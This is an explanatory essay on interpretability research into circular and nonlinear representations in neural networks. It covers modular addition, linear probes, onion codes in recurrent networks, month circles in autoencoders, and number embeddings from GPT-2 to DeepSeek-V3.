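| Is the day's number odd? | No | Yes | Yes |

There are 128 ways to label each of the seven days yes or no. With a single circle of any frequency, a linear probe can reproduce 44 of them: all yes, all no, and the 42 in which the yes days form an unbroken run around the circle. With two circles it can reproduce 114, and with three it can reproduce all 128. If the two circles have frequencies k = 1 and k = 2, the 14 missing labelings are those that alternate between yes and no around the week except for one pair of neighbouring days that share a label. Separating odd-numbered days from even-numbered ones is an example.

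Reading the day's number is harder than answering most of these questions. The best linear function of the k = 1 circle explains 66% of the variance in the numbers from 0 to 6, while the best for k = 3 explains only 13%. Much of the error at k = 1 comes from the jump from 6 back to 0, because the two points are neighbours on the circle but their numbers are as far apart as possible.

The network that adds modulo 113 has five circles in ten dimensions, and no linear probe can separate odd from even numbers perfectly there either. We can write the split as a list of 113 values, +1 for even and −1 for odd. Most of this list is a wave of frequency 56, but the network's highest key frequency is 52. The part that a linear function of the five circles can match is never larger than 0.29 at any number. Subtracting this part leaves a remainder that still has the right sign at every number but is uncorrelated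 with every linear probe. A perfect probe would have to correlate with this remainder, so none exists. A single circle at k = 56 would be enough to separate odd from even, just as one at k = 3 is enough for seven days.

These calculations assume exact circles with nothing else in the activations. Real activations may also contain weaker circles at other frequencies, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts for the months. A sensitive probe might therefore distinguish odd days from even ones in a language model even if the days form a clear ring in calendar order. The weaker circles would lie in the dimensions that a plot of the ring leaves out, which Olah warned about. But a frequency may also be present and too noisy to read. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wave of period T in a model's number embeddings is necessary but not sufficient for a linear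 probe to recover the remainder modulo T.

Fu and colleagues also show how easily the meanings of "linear" are confused. They describe number representations as "not linearly encoded", citing the small modular-addition networks, but in their own experiments linear probes recover remainders well from some models' number embeddings. Both statements can be true if "not linearly encoded" means that the embeddings are not a linear function of the number, while the probes test whether the remainder can be read out linearly.

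### Nonlinear computation on readable points

A network may also need a nonlinear step to compute with points that linear probes can read perfectly. In the clock algorithm, for example, the inputs and output are points on circles, but the network has to multiply cosines and sines to compute the output.

Any code, circular or not, would require a nonlinear operation like these products, because the task is to add two variable inputs on a cycle. Suppose a linear operation could turn the codes for a and b into a code for their sum modulo p. Raising b by one would then move the output by a fixed vector, whatever a is. After p such steps the sum is back where it started, so p times this vector must be zero. The vector is therefore zero, which makes the output the same for every sum, so it cannot be a code for the sum.

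The choice of code does affect where the nonlinear step is needed.

| Code for the day | Adding a fixed number of days | Adding a variable number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a straight line | Linear until Sunday, then a jump back | Linear until Sunday, then a jump back |
| Points on a circle | Linear (a rotation) | Nonlinear (products of coordinates) |
| One-hot vector | Linear (a reordering of the entries) | Nonlinear (products of entries) |

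Ordinary addition, which never wraps around, is linear if the numbers lie on a straight line. But a model that uses circles for ordinary sums, as Llama-3.1-8B does, needs a nonlinear step. The neurons with built-in multiplication that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 can perform this step.

### A code that stores position in length

A more serious challenge to linearity comes from recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat a sequence of up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and stores what it has read in a single state vector. At each step, values called gates control how much the new input overwrites each entry of the vector. When the network starts to repeat the sequence, its only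 information about the symbols is in this vector.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks with state vectors of 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest got 95% of sequences exactly right, the next smallest 97%, and the larger ones almost all of them. The researchers then intervened on the final state to test three hypotheses about how the networks stored the symbols. The first was that each position in the sequence has its own subspace, and the second was that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. To test these two, they looked for the subspaces with a form of distributed alignment search and swapped their contents between two sequences. The first two hypotheses are linear, and both failed completely in the two smallest networks.

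In the largest network, the gates for different entries of the state closed sharply at different times, so each position got its own entries. In a network whose state had 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested that each new symbol entered the same space as the earlier ones but at a smaller scale.

For the third test, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each symbol and a scale s for each position j. To change the symbol at position j, they computed

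h′ = h + sⱼ·(E_new − E_old), with sⱼ = g·γʲ + β·j + b,

where g, γ, β and b are fitted separately for each entry of the state vector. The main term, γʲ, makes the scale change exponentially with position. The table shows how often the network then repeated the intended sequence.

| Size of the state vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
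| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel the symbols off one at a time. They also built a toy version in which each symbol's scale is 0.4 times that of the one before. The sequence b, d, a then becomes

h = E_b + 0.4·E_d + 0.16·E_a.

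The largest contribution comes from b, so the network outputs b. It then receives b as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves d's contribution as the largest. A linear probe for "d in second position" cannot work in general, because d has the same direction in every position. In trained networks with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a small nonlinear network recovered 4%, and a probe that removed the symbols in order recovered 97%.

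The success of the scale-based intervention is not enough to show that a network uses a nonlinear code, because the intervention also works in the largest networks, where the linear hypotheses hold. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can imitate the larger networks' gates closely enough to work there. The case for a nonlinear code therefore also depends on the failed linear tests, and only the networks with 48 and 64 numbers fail all of them.

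One control experiment makes it less likely that the linear methods were too weak for small networks. It used GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as inputs and so could not remove the stored symbols one at a time. Those with 64 numbers in their hidden state stored pairs of symbols in subspaces, and the corresponding intervention worked 95% of the time.

The onion code breaks the rule of adding and scaling in a way that circles do not. Its contributions add up, but multiplying d's contribution by 0.4 moves d from the second position to the third instead of weakening it. Length therefore encodes part of the content, whereas on the weekday circle it mostly gives the strength of a feature. The onion code is still linear in its input, because it is a weighted sum of the symbols' vectors. So a code can be a linear function of what it stores even when linear probes can't read it.

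Csordás and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode everything linearly. The result is compatible with the weak form, that networks encode some things linearly. They acknowledge that an onion code is suited only to reading out a sequence in order or in reverse, and they did not test transformers.

### How far the word "nonlinear" fits

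The best reason to call circles nonlinear is that their content is in the angle, which vector arithmetic does not handle well. In the classic word-embedding example, King − Man + Woman lands near Queen, as if the difference between a man and a woman were one direction that works everywhere. If this also held on the k = 1 circle, adding Tuesday − Monday would move any day one day later. But adding it to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), at an angle of 164.8°, which is closest to Thursday, one day earlier.

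No other fixed vector would work, because the direction of "later" is different at each point on the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues had a related problem when they steered in a straight line from one day to another, because the model sometimes produced unrelated words. So a researcher who assumes every concept has one direction would steer the model badly.

However, a single matrix can move every day forward by one, by rotating the plane 51.4°, and rotation is a linear operation. One commenter on Mendel's post pointed out that the circle is essentially the only nontrivial representation of modular addition in the group-theoretic sense, in which each number acts as a matrix. Adding a fixed vector doesn't move every day forward by one because the code is not linear in the day's number, but the feature can still add to others and scale with intensity.

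The argument against calling circular representations "nonlinear" is that nearly all linear tools still work on them. PCA can find the plane, and linear probes can recover both coordinates of a point. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day using only linear maps and a chosen point on the circle, and the output weights of the network with p = 113 compute the answer linearly from its circles. By contrast, none of the linear methods that Csordás and colleagues tried worked on their two smallest networks. Calling both cases "nonlinear" would hide this difference.

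But these tools would work just as well on many other shapes. If a model placed day n at (n, n²), the days would lie on a parabola. They would still fit in a plane, two linear probes could read their coordinates, and a line could separate any single day from the rest. However, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, and no rotation would move every day forward by one. The weekday code is linear in Olah's sense, but that description is incomplete because it does not distinguish a circle from a parabola, or a week in calendar order from a shuffled one.

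## Does the size of a network change its circles?

The transformer that adds modulo 113 has roughly 227,000 weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 35,000 times as many. But the two networks also differ in task, training data and vocabulary, so a direct comparison of their circles can't isolate the effect of size.

Size can also mean the number of items a network has to fit into each dimension, and this may be what matters for a circle. The small transformer has 128 dimensions for 113 numbers and an equals sign, so it could give every token its own perpendicular direction. Llama-3.1-8B is more crowded, with 4,096 dimensions for about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 31 tokens per dimension.

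To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to change a network's width (the number of dimensions in its vectors) while keeping the task and data the same.

### Twelve months in a few dimensions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used an artificial version of the months in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Each document is a list of twelve ones and zeros recording which months it mentions. To generate a document, they picked a month at random and made the others less likely the further they were from it on the calendar. With the default settings, and ignoring a small random blur, the chosen month appears 95% of the time, its neighbours 91%, months two away 62%, months three away 12% and the opposite month 0.1%.

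They then trained autoencoders to compress each document f into m numbers and rebuild it. The compressed document is Wf, where the columns of the matrix W are the directions w₁ to w₁₂ for the months. The rebuilt value for month i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²·fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ), with j running over the other eleven months.

The first term is the month's own signal, and bᵢ is a learned constant. The sum is interference, the amount the other months contribute because their directions overlap with wᵢ.

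When the network's width, m, was below 6, the months formed a circle. From m = 6 to m = 10, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at m = 12 each month had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Only the width changed, so increasing the width alone can remove a circle.

The circle works at small m because interference between correlated features can help. A document that mentions December and February probably mentions January too, so the contributions of those two months to January's value are useful evidence. The usual account of superposition instead treats interference as noise for the ReLU to remove.

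We can work out how useful for m = 2. The best autoencoder without a ReLU then has

wᵢ·wⱼ = (1/6)·cos(30°·(i − j)).

Suppose the month signals in a document rise and fall smoothly around month 0, so that month j's signal, measured from its average, is fⱼ = cos(30°·j). Adding up all twelve contributions to month i gives exactly cos(30°·i), which is the right value. Month i's own signal supplies only one sixth of this, and the other eleven months supply the rest. Some detail is lost, because two numbers can record only which part of the year a document is about and how strongly.

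Opposite pairs keep more detail. If January and July have opposite directions of length 1, a document that mentions January gives July a value of −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. This fails only if a document mentions both months, which happens in about 0.5% of documents at the default settings. Twelve months in opposite pairs need six perpendicular lines, so this arrangement first fits at m = 6, the width at which the switch occurs. Without a ReLU, the −1 would count as an error, and the autoencoders without one kept the cyclic arrangement at these widths.

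Weight decay favours sharing directions. In the arrangement with opposite pairs, every month's direction has a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about 12. In the best solution without a ReLU, where months share directions, they add up to m, which is 6 at the width where the pairs first appear. A penalty on squared weights is therefore lower for the shared arrangement, and the difference grows when a network has to fit many items into few dimensions.

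### The months in real text

Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with text from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the", and recorded which occurred in each 20-line stretch. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" close to December. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a decoder without a ReLU could reconstruct them with an R² of 0.98.

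As the autoencoder got wider, the directions for the months became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals kept their order at widths where the months had already lost theirs. Months are more common words than Roman numerals, so the autoencoder probably gains more by giving them separate directions.

Weight decay had the expected effect on words in general. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800, but training with weight decay made the clusters at 800 clear.

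Karkada and colleagues' theory of word embeddings suggests that the circle of months would not fade in a wider language model. In their theory, the inner products between word vectors reproduce a table of how often words occur together. Once there are enough dimensions to reproduce the table, adding more leaves the circle in place. This differs from the autoencoder account because an autoencoder has to rebuild each word separately, which is harder when directions overlap, while a word embedding only has to match the table, which requires the overlaps.

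A language model does neither of these tasks exactly. Prieto and colleagues also found a ring of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is closer to the autoencoder's task than to predicting the next word. Llama-3.1-8B also has about 31 tokens per dimension, which may be too many for its circle to be evidence for one account over the other.

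### Circles that do not come from a lack of room

Lack of room can't explain the circles in modular addition, because the transformer with p = 113 has more dimensions than numbers. Correlations between the inputs can't explain them either, since each pair of numbers occurs only once in the whole table. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of feature:

- A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January". A linear classifier can detect it. These features form a circle only if they are correlated and the network has a reason to share directions among them.
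- A *value-coding* feature records a quantity, such as cos(wn), and a linear probe can read it. Plotting a cosine against the matching sine gives a circle, however much room the network has.

One test used an MLP that adds modulo 113, with 100 dimensions for each number. Keeping only the directions that carried the cosines and sines of its key frequencies gave an accuracy of 94.0%. Removing only those directions reduced the full network's accuracy to 3.1%.

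A second network classified the direction from one American city to another as one of eight compass directions. Probes fitted on the embeddings of some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, so the embeddings contained a map. The network's accuracy was 93.2% when only the two coordinates were kept and 22.4% when they were removed. In both networks, the shape in the plot comes from quantities that the later layers depend on.

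The distinction also affects whether circles count as linear. Prieto and colleagues suggest that value codes may be an exception to the rule that features add and scale, because doubling a cosine gives either the cosine of a different angle or a number too large to be a cosine. This is a problem for a circle only if we treat each coordinate as a separate feature, since doubling both coordinates leaves the angle unchanged.

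If the circles in modular addition are value codes, they should persist in networks with many dimensions per number, and they do. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 at widths from 32 to 512 and found circular embeddings in both narrow and wide networks. They also found them at a width of 1,024, or about 17 dimensions per number. The circle of artificial months, by contrast, had disappeared at one dimension per month.

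They did not report how the share of networks with circles depends on width. The share seems to depend on depth, since circles were much rarer in their networks with two to four layers than in those with one. The one-layer runs included a wider range of widths, though, so the comparison is not exact.

### What width changes in modular addition

Among the networks that formed circles, width affected how they appeared to use the circles. Networks change from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern as the share of ordinary rather than constant attention rises. Zhong and colleagues found that the share needed for this change increased almost linearly with width.

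Their explanation is that greater width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. An attention head assigns a single number to each pair of positions at any width, while the MLP in a wider network gets longer vectors and more neurons. A wide network can therefore rely on its MLP, which suits the pizza algorithm, even when ordinary attention is available.

This trend suggested that a very wide network might follow the pizza pattern even with fully ordinary attention. At a width of 1,024, it took several tries to find one that did, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. One success in several tries doesn't show that such networks are typical.

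Both measures describe only the logits, so width may affect only how much the output still depends on the distance between the inputs, not what attention does.

### Peaks without readable numbers

Fu and colleagues instead kept the size of their networks roughly constant, at around 300 million parameters, and varied the architecture, the data and the task. They trained most of them on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each number from 0 to 999 was a single token, and they studied the embeddings of these thousand tokens.

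They applied two tests for each period T. The first looks for a peak at that period in the Fourier transform of the embeddings. The second fits a linear probe to n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10, the probe has to name the last digit. They report its success as

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

expressed as a percentage, so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. At T = 10, a κ of 85 means that the probe gets about 87% of the numbers right.

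Numbers on a clean circle of period 10 would pass both tests. But a peak is not enough for the probe to work, and the proof of their Theorem 1 shows why with a code of just one dimension:

e(n) = Ar + Bm,

where r is n mod T and m is the number of whole times that T goes into n. With T = 10, the number 47 has r = 7 and m = 4.

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and all those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43. Nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits perfectly. If B is 50 instead, 47 is at 235, 48 at 240, 49 at 245 and 50 at 250. The numbers are in ordinary counting order, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times.

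A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten stretches and assign one digit to each. Only about one number in ten in a long stretch ends in the assigned digit, so the accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. The peak at period 10 is still exactly as high as before. The power at period T and its harmonics (the waves that fit a whole number of times into T) equals N times the variance among the averages for the different remainders, where N is the number of tokens. Here those averages are 5 apart, whatever B is.

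The peak therefore measures how far apart the groups' averages are, while the probe's success also depends on how much each group spreads out. The first part of the theorem shows that if there is no power at period T or its harmonics, all the groups have the same average, so a linear probe cannot tell them apart.

### What changed the number codes at a fixed size

Trained networks showed the same gap between peaks and readable numbers. Fu and colleagues compared a transformer with two recurrent designs, the recent Gated DeltaNet and the older long short-term memory network (LSTM).

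| Network | Parameters | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 320 million | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 318 million | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | 232 million | Chance | Chance |
| LSTM with residual connections | 232 million | 85 | 39 |

The plain LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its ratio of between-group to within-group variation, measured along the best direction, was about a hundred times smaller.

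The LSTM is the smallest network in the table, but its size is unlikely to explain its failure. In the last row, residual connections raised κ well above chance at both periods. These connections add a layer's input to its output and need no extra weights, so the improvement came from how the layers were connected.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, also mattered. The transformer in the table used Muon. With AdamW, the optimizer used for the LSTM, its κ at T = 10 fell to 72, although the architecture, size and text were the same.

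Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and its optimizer fixed and altered what it could learn from the text.

| Change to training | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Each number can interact with at most seven others | 77.2 |
| The model sees only 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| Each number can interact with at most one other | 53.0 |
| Numbers can't interact with each other | 45.0 |
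| The model sees only two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers come from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number is a random draw | Chance |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every change. In the last row, the random draws preserved only how often each number occurs. These frequencies are periodic, probably because people write round numbers more often, and that periodicity was enough to produce the peaks. Last digits became readable only when the model had information about which words and other numbers each number appears with.

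Readable codes may also help with later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one first trained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. The random numbers may have harmed that model in other ways, so this doesn't prove the readable codes caused the difference.

### Large networks that only add

Fu and colleagues trained transformers of around 300 million parameters from random starting weights on addition alone, without language, as in the small networks. These transformers are about 1,400 times the size of the one with p = 113. The experiments used two optimizers, with two sets of starting weights for each.

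When the sums had up to nine digits, the numbers spanned several three-digit tokens. All the runs developed peaks at the same periods, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The embeddings also had a circular structure. A probe that mapped each number to a point on a circle placed 84% of unseen numbers nearest to the correct point for their last digit.

When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, the results varied between runs. The peaks appeared at different frequencies, the probes stayed near chance, and the circular probe's accuracy was 11%. With AdamW, one run generalised after a delay, as in grokking, and the other never generalised.

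The difference comes from the way the tokens divide up the sum. If cᵢ is one three-digit block of the answer, then

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000.

For example, 700 + 800 puts 500 in that block and carries 1 to the next. The network therefore has to do modular addition even though nobody gave it a modular task. A sum that fits in one token never wraps round, so it doesn't require modular addition.

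The modulus of 1,000 may also explain why the periods are stable. With a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers in a way that preserves addition can turn any frequency into any other. But no such relabelling can change the wave of period 2 when the modulus is 1,000, because no other wave depends only on whether a number is odd or even.

The periods changed with the base. In networks trained on six-digit sums in base 10, probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of smaller numbers with no common factor, so addition in those bases splits into independent smaller problems, while addition in base 16 doesn't split this way because 16 = 2⁴. This can't be the whole explanation, because in base 16, as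 in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each input is odd or even.

These networks were all large for modular addition. Whether they formed regular circles depended on how the numbers were written.

### From 124 million to 671 billion parameters

Fu and colleagues also applied their probes to eight published language models. Negative values in the table mean the probe did slightly worse than chance.

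| Model | Parameters | κ, mod 10 | κ, mod 3 | κ, mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
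| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

For last digits, size makes no visible difference, though the largest network is more than 5,000 times the size of the smallest. GPT-2 even does better than the 320-million-parameter transformer in the controlled experiments, so the amount or kind of training seems to matter more than size.

DeepSeek-V3 stands out on remainders that don't fit the decimal system. It is the only model with readable remainders modulo 7, and it also reaches 92.0 modulo 9, where no other model exceeds 31. Scale may not be the cause, because DeepSeek-V3 is also among the newest of these models and learned from different data. Larger models also generally have longer embedding vectors, which give a linear probe more directions to use.

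The results modulo 3 suggest that size is not the only factor. Mamba-2.8B has an almost perfect κ, while Falcon-Mamba-7B, with more than twice as many parameters, reaches less than half that value. GPT-2 XL has twelve times the parameters of GPT-2 and does no better. Llama-3.2-3B does clearly better than Llama-3.2-1B (73.7 against 34.3), but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

The larger models show no advantage on longer numbers either. For numbers of up to six digits that took up two or three tokens, Fu and colleagues read the remainders from activations in the middle layers. For the last three digits, GPT-2 reached a κ of 98.1 and Llama-3-8B reached 92.1.

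### Days and months in models of different sizes

Fu and colleagues did not test days or months, and they say it is an open question whether peaks and readable groups can also occur without each other there. The evidence on calendar circles comes from separate studies of individual models.

A model doesn't need billions of parameters to form the circles, since GPT-2 small has them for both days and months even though it fails at calendar sums. A possible parallel is that the narrow autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues grouped words into sensible clusters even when they reconstructed the words poorly (R² below 0.3). A network may learn where items belong relative to each other before it represents each of them well enough to use. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can do many of the sums, but they are newer than GPT-2 and trained on different text as well as larger, so their success doesn't show that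 size made the difference.

The contrast in sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues measured between the days and the arcs doesn't consistently grow with size either. It was weakest in GPT-2 XL, the smallest of their three models, but stronger in Mistral-7B than in the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B. Depth doesn't explain the weak contrast in GPT-2 XL, because such contrasts tend to sharpen with more layers, and it has 48 layers while the other two models have 32.

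In these studies, the models with rings of days or months have between 124 million and 8 billion parameters. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL belong to the same family, but the two teams that examined them used different prompts, layers and methods, so their results don't show how a ring changes with model size.

### Testing size alone

Autoencoders are the only networks in which a controlled experiment has shown width changing the shape of a circle. In modular addition, changing the width altered the pattern of the logits but left the circles in place. For ordinary numbers, changes in data, architecture, optimizer and tokens had large effects while network size stayed nearly constant. The data and the task already explain, without reference to size, why language models arrange the months in calendar order and why small networks arrange numbers in an arbitrary order.

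To test directly whether width changes the circles, researchers could train transformers with widths from 16 to 4,096 on the same sums modulo 113, using many random starts at each width. They would have to keep the depth fixed and try several strengths of weight decay, because the same strength can have different effects at different widths. They could then record how many networks form circles and how many key frequencies each network keeps.

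Researchers would also need to intervene on the networks to find out whether the algorithm changes with width. For example, they could move *a* forward and *b* back by the same number of steps on one circle. The sum would stay the same, so the clock algorithm's score for that circle should not change, while the pizza algorithm's score should rise or fall with the new distance between the inputs. Repeating this at every width would show whether the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found marks a change in how networks use their circles.

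For language models, the test would vary the width while keeping the text, tokens and depth fixed. If the months behave as they do in an autoencoder, their vectors should become more nearly perpendicular as the model gets wider. If they behave as they do in word embeddings, the circle should remain. At each width, researchers could change the starting month and copy activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums, as Engels et al. and Feucht et al. did in single models. This would show whether wider models use the circle differently, even if it looks the same when plotted.
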